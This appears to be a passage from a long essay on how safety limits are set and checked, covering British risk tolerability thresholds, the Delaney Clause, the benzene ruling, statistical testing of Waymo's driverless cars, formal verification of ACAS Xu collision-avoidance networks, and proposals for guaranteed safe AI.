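These are guidelines, and most decisions fall in the middle region. "Reasonably practicable" comes from British law, under which an employer must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, suppose a £30,000 guard would halve an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten workers. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.01 deaths on average. If the employer values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £20,000. The guard costs more than that, but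 not grossly more, so the employer should probably fit it. If the value were £1 million, the benefit would be only £10,000, and the employer could reasonably refuse.

A company that meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 may therefore still be breaking the law. The numbers are easy to misuse in other ways, for example by comparing the risk from one machine with a limit meant for a worker's total risk. Some engineers consider the problem widespread. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, objects to how industry uses HSE's figures.

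The British limits and the aviation limit have different origins but are surprisingly compatible. At the accident rate of the 1960s, a pilot who flew 800 hours a year had about a 1 in 1,250 chance of a severe accident each year. If every such accident had killed the pilot, that risk would have been just inside the British limit for workers. A passenger who flies ten hours a year on an aircraft that just meets the 10⁻⁷ total for its systems has an annual risk of death from system failures of at most 1 in a million, the edge of the broadly acceptable region.

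### When many people can die at once

Limits on individual risk don't depend on how many people share the risk. Suppose a factory has a 1 in a million chance each year of exploding and killing everyone nearby. Each neighbour's risk is the same whether there are ten neighbours or 10,000, but with 10,000 the explosion could destroy a town.

Regulators set lower limits on the frequency of accidents that kill more people. The UK Health and Safety Executive's guideline is that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, an accident that kills exactly 50 people causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. An accident that kills 500 would have to be ten times rarer, at 1 in 50,000 a year, to keep the same average. Lowering the limit in proportion to the number of deaths therefore doesn't require any extra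 aversion to large accidents.

Some regulators go further and require the average number of deaths per year to fall as accidents get larger. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites permits accidents with at least ten deaths once in 100,000 years, but accidents with at least 100 deaths only once in 10 million years, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

One reason to be stricter about large accidents is that they can overwhelm hospitals, wipe out a community or destroy trust in an industry. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* mentions public reaction to major disasters as one reason why society may want tighter control. Risk estimates for very large accidents are also less reliable, because few or none have happened. But dying alongside others is no worse for the victim than dying alone. More people die if a regulator spends money on preventing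 one disaster when the same money could have prevented a larger number of separate deaths.

Two deaths are enough for aviation regulators to classify a failure condition as catastrophic. The limit on its probability does not tighten further as the number of possible deaths rises, so it is the same for an aircraft with 50 seats as for one with 500.

### A law that demanded zero

In 1958 the US Congress took the opposite approach with food. Under the Delaney Clause, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress added a similar clause for colours in 1960. DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) explains that the rule applies however low the risk to people is.

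In the 1950s, chemists usually measured residues in food in parts per million, and anything below that counted as absent. As their instruments improved to parts per billion, and for some substances to parts per trillion, they found traces of carcinogens in food that had seemed free of them. The law became much stricter in practice, although Congress had not changed its wording and the food was no more dangerous.

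Officials and legislators looked for ways around the clause. When the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because of tumours in rats, Congress passed a law to stop the ban. In 1982 the FDA decided that the clause covers an additive if the additive as a whole causes cancer, but not if it merely contains a trace of a carcinogen. An appeals court accepted this reading two years later in a case about a green dye.

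The FDA wanted to approve two dyes for cosmetics and externally applied drugs because it put the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had meant the Delaney Clause to be "extraordinarily rigid" and allowed no exception for trivial risks. In 1992 another court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food.

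Regulators could weigh risks against benefits for pesticide residues on raw food, but the Delaney Clause applied when residues became concentrated in processed food. Perversely, the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny risk of cancer while farmers went on using an older, more dangerous one. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause. The replacement standard requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from total exposure, normally with an extra tenfold margin to protect children.

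For additives the zero rule remains, and in January 2025 the FDA applied it to Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and medicines. Two studies had found thyroid tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of it. The FDA concluded in *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025) that the tumours arose through a hormonal effect to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not get them. The highest human exposure was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and rats showed no relevant effect at 35.8. (The FDA puts the margin at 210-fold, but these two figures give 143.)

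The FDA found that the dye met its ordinary standard of "a reasonable certainty of no harm", but the Delaney Clause required it to ban the dye. Manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove it from food and until January 2028 to remove it from medicines. The FDA had already ended its use in cosmetics in 1990 because of the same kind of tumours in rats, but the dye remained legal in food for more than three decades afterwards.

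### The benzene ruling

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, held that nobody could show that any level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1.

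In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Before OSHA could tighten a limit, it had to find that the existing one posed a significant risk to workers, which it had not tried to do. Stevens pointed out that Congress had considered a bill to protect workers from "any" impairment of health. One senator asked how anyone could meet that standard in Florida, where there were mosquitoes, and Congress changed "any" to "material".

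OSHA had not fully followed its own principle either. If only zero exposure was safe, it should have required each industry to get as close to zero as it could. Instead, it set the same limit for all of them, largely for administrative convenience.

Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion risk of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. But the first figure is for a single drink, while the second is for regular exposure. If 227 million Americans, the population in 1980, each took five drinks of water a day, a one-in-a-billion risk per drink would kill about one person a day, so the risk is much less clearly insignificant when counted over a period of time.

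An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a working life of 45 years. Under the British scheme, the risk would fall in the tolerable region, and employers would have to reduce it further wherever reasonably practicable. Under the American ruling, OSHA first had to show that the risk was significant. OSHA later made that case with its own risk estimates and brought in the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The ruling delayed the limit by about nine years, during which workers could legally breathe ten times as much benzene.

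### Should any limit be zero?

The delay over benzene is one argument for rules that allow no risk. OSHA had argued that having to prove the size of each risk would mean waiting for workers to die. A ban on all carcinogens also leaves manufacturers much less to lobby about, because when a law permits small risks, every manufacturer has a reason to commission a low estimate, which the regulator then has to refute.

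Low estimates also deserve suspicion. The figure of 1 in 19 billion for the dye came from extrapolating the effects of large doses in animals to tiny doses in people, which no experiment can check directly. Ord and colleagues argued that when any calculated risk is that small, the chance that the method is wrong matters far more than the number itself. Many people would also reasonably refuse even a tiny risk from a dye, since it does little except make food or cosmetics look more attractive.

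But a zero rule for one hazard can increase others. Without saccharin, some people would have eaten more sugar. A ban on a well-studied additive may lead manufacturers to switch to one that has no finding against it because it has been tested less thoroughly. Zero rules can also be very expensive when they cover things that people need. Stevens noted that American workplaces used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and that OSHA's policy could impose enormous costs for little benefit.

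Pressure also sometimes kept the Delaney Clause from being applied. Congress kept saccharin on the market, and Red No. 3 stayed in food for 35 years after the FDA accepted that it caused cancer in rats. The agency finally acted after advocacy groups petitioned it.

The rule against single failures in aircraft is a more successful prohibition. It also protects against false precision, because a manufacturer can't escape it by calculating a very small probability. But it applies to a design feature that engineers can look for and remove, usually by adding a second part, and doesn't require zero risk of a crash. Zero rules seem to work best when they forbid something identifiable that people can do without, such as a dye or a design with no backup. Rules that forbid risk itself work badly because nobody can show that they have complied.

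### What people measured and what they chose

None of these limits came from measurement alone, and even the Delaney Clause depends on laboratory findings.

| Limit | Measured or estimated | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | The accident rate in the 1960s and the share due to systems | That new aircraft should do no worse; 100 failure conditions with equal shares |
| Safety integrity levels | Failure rates of hardware | Tenfold steps, and the target risk that decides which level is needed |
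| British individual limits | Death rates in different jobs and in everyday life | Where to draw the lines, and a tenfold stricter limit for the public |
| Limits for multiple deaths | How often accidents happen and how many they kill | How much rarer a larger accident must be |
| Delaney Clause | Whether an additive causes cancer in a test | That no benefit can justify such an additive |
| Benzene ruling | The risk at a given exposure | What counts as significant |

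Severe accidents are now much rarer than one per million flight hours. If regulators repeated the original calculation with a rate of one per 10 million, the limit for each failure condition would be 10⁻¹⁰. They have left it at 10⁻⁹ because they judge the present level of safety to be acceptable.

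## Driverless cars and the limits of testing

Regulators can set a limit of one failure in a billion hours without knowing how anyone would check that a system meets it. The obvious way is to run the system and count the failures, and a short formula gives the time that would take.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed *n* independent trials without a failure, and every trial has the same probability of failure, *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. Statisticians usually stop believing in luck at 5%, so the highest value of *p* that remains credible is the one for which

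(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 trips without a crash, a taxi firm can claim with 95% confidence only that it crashes on fewer than about one trip in 100.

For the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, *n* is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries, even if nothing failed. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

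*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) drew this conclusion for software at NASA. It also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these also require far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the majority can outvote a version that fails. This achieves the required reliability only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment can establish independence for such rare failures.

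*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much a failure-free record should change an assessor's beliefs. Suppose the assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A year without failure therefore gives a 50% chance of surviving a second year, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving the next 100,000 years.

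IEC 61508 is the standard that defines the safety integrity levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level but acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### 275 million miles

Human drivers are far less reliable than airliners, so a car that only has to match them should need less testing. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much testing it would need. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

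That is the best case, in which the cars kill no one. If they killed people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. The same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Injury rates are much easier to measure. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do.

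Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure, which assumes a fleet of 100 cars, silly and points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before putting its cars on sale. A fleet of 100,000 cars would already be in service, so the public would be taking part in the test.

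Strigini offered a better objection in a message that Jones quotes. Nobody would develop a driverless car without abundant precautions, so the company already has some grounds for confidence before the first mile. That confidence is hard to quantify without wishful thinking. Conservative Bayesian methods do it by asking engineers for a few beliefs they can defend and assuming the worst about everything else. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) apply this approach to an expert's claim about a failure probability, made with a stated confidence. If the expert is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the worst case assigns the remaining 1% probability to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 1.1%, mostly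 because of the expert's doubt.

A record without deaths reduces doubt about a car's safety. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, from design reviews and simulation, that their car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the rate is exactly a tenth with probability 90% and just above the human rate with probability 10%. Each mile without a death makes the lower rate more likely, and after 76 million miles its probability reaches 95%. The design evidence has saved about 200 million miles of testing. But if the engineers start out only 50% confident, they need 300 million miles, and the design evidence has saved nothing. For the aviation limit, engineers with 90% initial confidence in a rate ten times better would still need about 830 million hours of flying. Strigini concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence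 after safe operation depends heavily on prior confidence.

### What Waymo's miles have settled

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Waymo's researchers compare its crash rates with those of people driving in the same places. They take human crashes from police records, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury crash rate, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and none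 of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, has independently compared driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They did this because driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact. They judged that only 22% of the crashes would have been reported, even counting doubtful cases. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same areas and years.

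| Source and period | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, to January 2025 | Intersection crashes with an injury | – | – | 96% (87–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Crashes worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Non-fatal injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
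| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals in the last three rows come from Waymo's crash counts, assuming the human rates are exact. Waymo had only three crashes in the serious category, while average human drivers would have had about 58.

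These results are hard to explain away. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Empty cars could explain some of the reduction, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 48% of Waymo's crashes, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. The age of other people's cars does not account for the gap either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims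 than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

The data therefore establish that Waymo has fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than human drivers on surface streets in the cities it serves. They don't establish whether this is also true on freeways or in snow, and they don't cover other companies. Teoh and colleagues point out that those companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them.

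Data from more miles of driving has resolved some early uncertainties about Waymo's safety. Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes with cyclists, so Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had nine crashes that injured cyclists, against an expected 65. It also had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, but that difference could still be due to chance.

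### Fatalities

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers on comparable streets had 4,895 fatal crash involvements, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts each vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways.) At the human rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and the chance of having none would have been 33%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles, so Waymo's record was compatible with a rate nearly three times that of human drivers.

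The larger record is almost long enough to show whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is below the human rate. At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had been in none, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, and with one it would be 1.7, both below the human rate. With two it would be 2.3, which is inconclusive. The result could therefore depend on one or two crashes, and the comparisons count every crash regardless of fault, even if a speeding driver hit a Waymo waiting at a red light. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and does not report fatal crashes separately.

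Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This result can support the initial confidence that engineers use in a conservative Bayesian calculation, as long as the simulation is faithful.

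### Hazards that a good average can hide

In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars after minor collisions with barriers in the road, according to a Reuters story cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). In December 2025 it issued another software recall because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. The National Transportation Safety Board has since begun investigating a collision in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

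None of this shows up clearly in a crash rate. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 1,000 stopped school buses, and one such pass in 10,000 injures a child. That adds an average of 0.1 injuries, while Waymo's record contains more than 180 injury crashes. The fault would be undetectable in the totals, even though it is obvious to anyone who watches the cars near a school.

Weather can expose a hazard in the same way, because driving on dry roads is no evidence of how a car behaves in a flood. Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area by June 2026 without a serious injury, but floods "stumped" them and led Waymo to suspend its service there, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

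### When the car changes

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure. For a driverless car, this would require the same software, the same roads and the same traffic throughout. According to Strigini, the engineer Philip Koopman has observed that such assumptions are normally wrong. A company improves its software by training it on new data and correcting its mistakes, so an earlier version may have driven most of the recorded miles.

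Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases. It argues that researchers have long done the same for older safety features such as automatic braking, and that recent miles dominate because the fleet is growing. It drove at least 90 million of those miles in the first half of 2026, or about 15 million a month. Pooling fairly measures the service's record so far, but it doesn't show that the latest release is safe.

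A release in use for one month might cover 15 million miles. Average human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes over that distance, so a month is plenty of time to notice if the release is as bad as a human driver. Human drivers would have about three crashes with serious injuries, which is barely enough for a test, and 0.3 fatal crashes. Even if the release killed nobody, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 20 per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate.

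Miles driven with the old software still provide some evidence about the new software if the two are similar, but the mileage alone doesn't show how much weight that evidence deserves. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that makes fatal crashes a hundred times as likely, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected rate of fatal crashes almost doubles, however many miles the previous version drove. To keep using the old record, the company needs evidence from reviews, simulation and tests of the new version that the update is harmless.

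The roads a fleet drives on also change. Waymo has few freeway miles, and none of its cities in the comparison gets much snow, so a clean record in Phoenix is weak evidence of safety during a Chicago winter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* addresses this problem for insurers, who must price a fleet's liability when the fleet moves into conditions its claims history doesn't cover.

### Three standards for a safe driver

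Judging whether a car is safe enough requires a standard, even if its crash rate is measured perfectly. The simplest standard is that the car crashes less often than human drivers do on average. Teoh and colleagues consider this comparison important but say that passing it does not make a fleet "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the same complaint in its headline.

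Whether a driverless car is safer than a human depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If removing drunk drivers removed all those crashes and hardly any miles, the human rate would fall from 1.09 to 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A car with a rate of 0.76 would then be 30% safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober one. The fleet would also need about 466 million miles without a death to show that it matched sober drivers, instead of the 275 million needed to show that it matched all drivers. Waymo compares its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

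Britain chose a stricter human benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for their use to make the roads safer overall. A careful and competent driver doesn't pass a stopped school bus, so a car that did so could fall short even if its crash rate were excellent. The weakness of this standard is that the driver is hypothetical, so somebody has to decide what such a driver would have done at each moment before a crash.

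The third standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. It has no numerical threshold and doesn't use a human driver as a benchmark. It resembles the ISO/IEC definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Waymo applies it before each release by comparing the software with acceptance criteria, which are limits set in advance for judging whether the residual risk is acceptable. In its safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, Waymo explains why meeting these criteria is enough. It treats the crash comparisons as a later check on that process. Unlike an average, this standard can cover a specific hazard such as floods, but outsiders have to trust whoever decides what is reasonable.

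The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires a system to be free of unreasonable risk and not to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules was due to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving that would rely on a safety case, audits and monitoring of cars in service.

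### Averages and the cost of delay

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Koopman objects to any standard that considers only average safety. A fleet could halve total deaths while killing more pedestrians, which would shift risk from people in cars to people on foot. It could also drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. A human driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't use a good record over the previous million miles as a defence, and Koopman sees no reason why a company should be able to. His post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) also mentions behaviour that degrades trust.

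The argument against waiting for safer driverless cars is that human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. Jonathan Adkins complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (2026), a statement from American state road safety officials, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the choice between deploying cars slightly safer than people now and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that earlier deployment prevented more harm. If cars with a 10% lower fatality rate had done a tenth of American driving in 2013, they would have saved about 330 lives that year.

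That calculation assumes somebody knows the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would take about 22 billion miles of driving to show that their fatality rate is 10% lower than the human one. Early deployment can also backfire. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise car dragged one in 2023, both companies' programmes closed, which ended any chance of those cars saving lives later.

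The argument against delay is strong for Waymo where it already operates. Serious injuries are down by about 95%, so a rise in deaths would be surprising. But Koopman's objection doesn't require keeping such a fleet off the road, since Waymo can correct how its cars behave around school buses while they continue to drive. A competitor that publishes no mileage has much less evidence to weigh against the risk of deploying too early, and it can't rely on Waymo's record.

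## Aircraft collision avoidance and the limits of proof

A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a model, including some so rare that no fleet would meet them in centuries, while a test covers only the situations that come up in it. This is the best argument against the view that absolute safety is out of reach. If engineers could prove that a controller never causes a collision, they would not need three billion hours of flying to check it. Researchers have attempted such a proof for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

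### From a probabilistic model to 45 neural networks

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers modeled the encounter as a Markov decision process in which the aircraft has imperfect information about its own state and the intruder's. A computer then calculated the best advice for every situation, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The system therefore depends on probabilities, and its designers did not aim for zero risk.

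The result was a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft are at the same altitude. Its inputs are the intruder's distance, angle and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

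An engineer can read every entry in a table, but a network also gives advice for all the situations between the entries. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests can't rule out bad advice in situations they didn't cover.

### Proving what a network will never advise

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to prove statements about all the inputs in a region at once. The method relies on the simplicity of each node in these networks, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Every node is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off nodes, the whole network reduces to linear equations.

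Suppose a network has one input *x* and two nodes, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and its output is their sum. Checking three cases proves that the output can't exceed 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. If only the first node is on, the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1. If both are off, *x* is zero and so is the output. Both nodes can't be on at once, so these cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

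An ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes and therefore 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them:

1. Describe the violation to look for, for example that the intruder is straight ahead and closing but "clear of conflict" gets the best score.
2. Search for values that satisfy the linear equations, ignoring the on-off rule for the moment.
3. Where the values break the rule at some node, adjust them. If the same node needs adjusting five times, treat "on" and "off" as separate cases.
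4. Use the limits on the inputs to work out the possible range of each node's total. A node whose total is always positive is always on, so it needs no separate cases.
5. If some set of values satisfies everything, it is an input that causes the violation. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no such input.

Katz and colleagues found that after they had split about a tenth of the nodes into cases, the rest often settled themselves. They checked ten properties, including these:

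| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: always "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
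| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The "false" result came with a specific input that produces the wrong advice, so a failed proof still shows engineers an error to fix. But each property covers only a single piece of advice. A network that never gives "clear of conflict" to an aircraft with an intruder ahead might still advise a turn in the wrong direction, or change its advice ten seconds later.

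### A proof attempt that found collisions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions over a whole encounter. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision, where the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For each one, they calculated which situations a second earlier could have led to it, given the networks' advice. They repeated this until no earlier situation was left or the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart, the distance at which encounters begin.

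To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They could then run the networks on every rounded input instead of analysing the nodes. If a chain led back to the start of an encounter, they replayed it on the original system without rounding.

The method assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Even with these generous assumptions, it usually found a near-collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder coming from behind, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near-collision, probably because the angle to an intruder jumps from −180° to 180° as the intruder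 passes directly behind.

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same assumptions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, there were about 17 near-collisions in 1.5 million simulations. When they started at different altitudes, the average for the same number of simulations was only 0.07, which means a 93% chance of finding none. Working backwards also found failures at far higher speeds than any in 150 million simulations. The case for proof is very strong here, because a large and sensible test programme would have missed failures that working backwards found.

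They did prove safety for part of the operating range. With rounding, the system had no near-collisions when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, and the system is meant to work at speeds as low as about 70 miles per hour. They found another near-collision at 657 miles per hour.

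The proof also applies only to the version with rounding. Bak and Tran suggest that this could suit certification, since a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. The networks would then behave much like the lookup table they replaced.

### What the proofs leave out

Proofs about ACAS Xu depend on a model of the encounter, and the model omits much of what happens in the air:

- **Sensor error.** Bak and Tran assume exact positions and speeds. A proof can allow for errors up to a stated limit, like the bounded pushes on the drone, but someone then has to justify the limit.
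- **Pilot response.** A remote pilot who takes five seconds to obey, while the aircraft close at 2,000 feet per second, uses up almost two miles.
- **Intruders that turn.** If the intruder is faster and its pilot wants to hit the other aircraft, no advice can guarantee an escape.
- **Time between checks.** The model looks for collisions once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second could cross the entire 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. (Standard methods can close this gap at the cost of more caution.)
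- **Rounding in real computers.** Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.
- **Anything without a variable.** The inputs describe one intruder, so the proofs do not cover an encounter with two.

Researchers can fill some of these gaps. Bak and Tran describe an earlier method that allows for sensor uncertainty, inexact turns and pilot delay, although that work used a simpler system with both aircraft speeds fixed. A larger model makes the proof harder, however, and no model can include everything that might go wrong in the air.

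### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to advanced AI. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The paper argues that developers should have to supply such evidence themselves above some threshold of risk or capability.

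Suppose an AI proposes how to route electricity through a national grid. The world model would give the probabilities of equipment faults and surges in demand, and the consequences of opening each switch. The specification might require that the AI's plan raise the chance of a blackout that day by at most one in a million, compared with doing nothing. If the verifier accepted a proof that the plan met this requirement, the plan would go ahead. Otherwise a simpler backup controller would take over.

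"Guaranteed" here means that the probability of harm has a proved upper limit. The limit can be very low, but the proposal does not require it to be zero. The approach resembles the barrier certificates that bounded the delivery robot's risk, applied to a much larger model.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made stronger claims in a 2023 paper that called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their examples included DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous pathogens. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and a proof showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Tegmark argued that AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative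 ones, should be illegal, as selling a drug without them already is. Because he would accept quantitative bounds, his position is close to that of Dalrymple and colleagues.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

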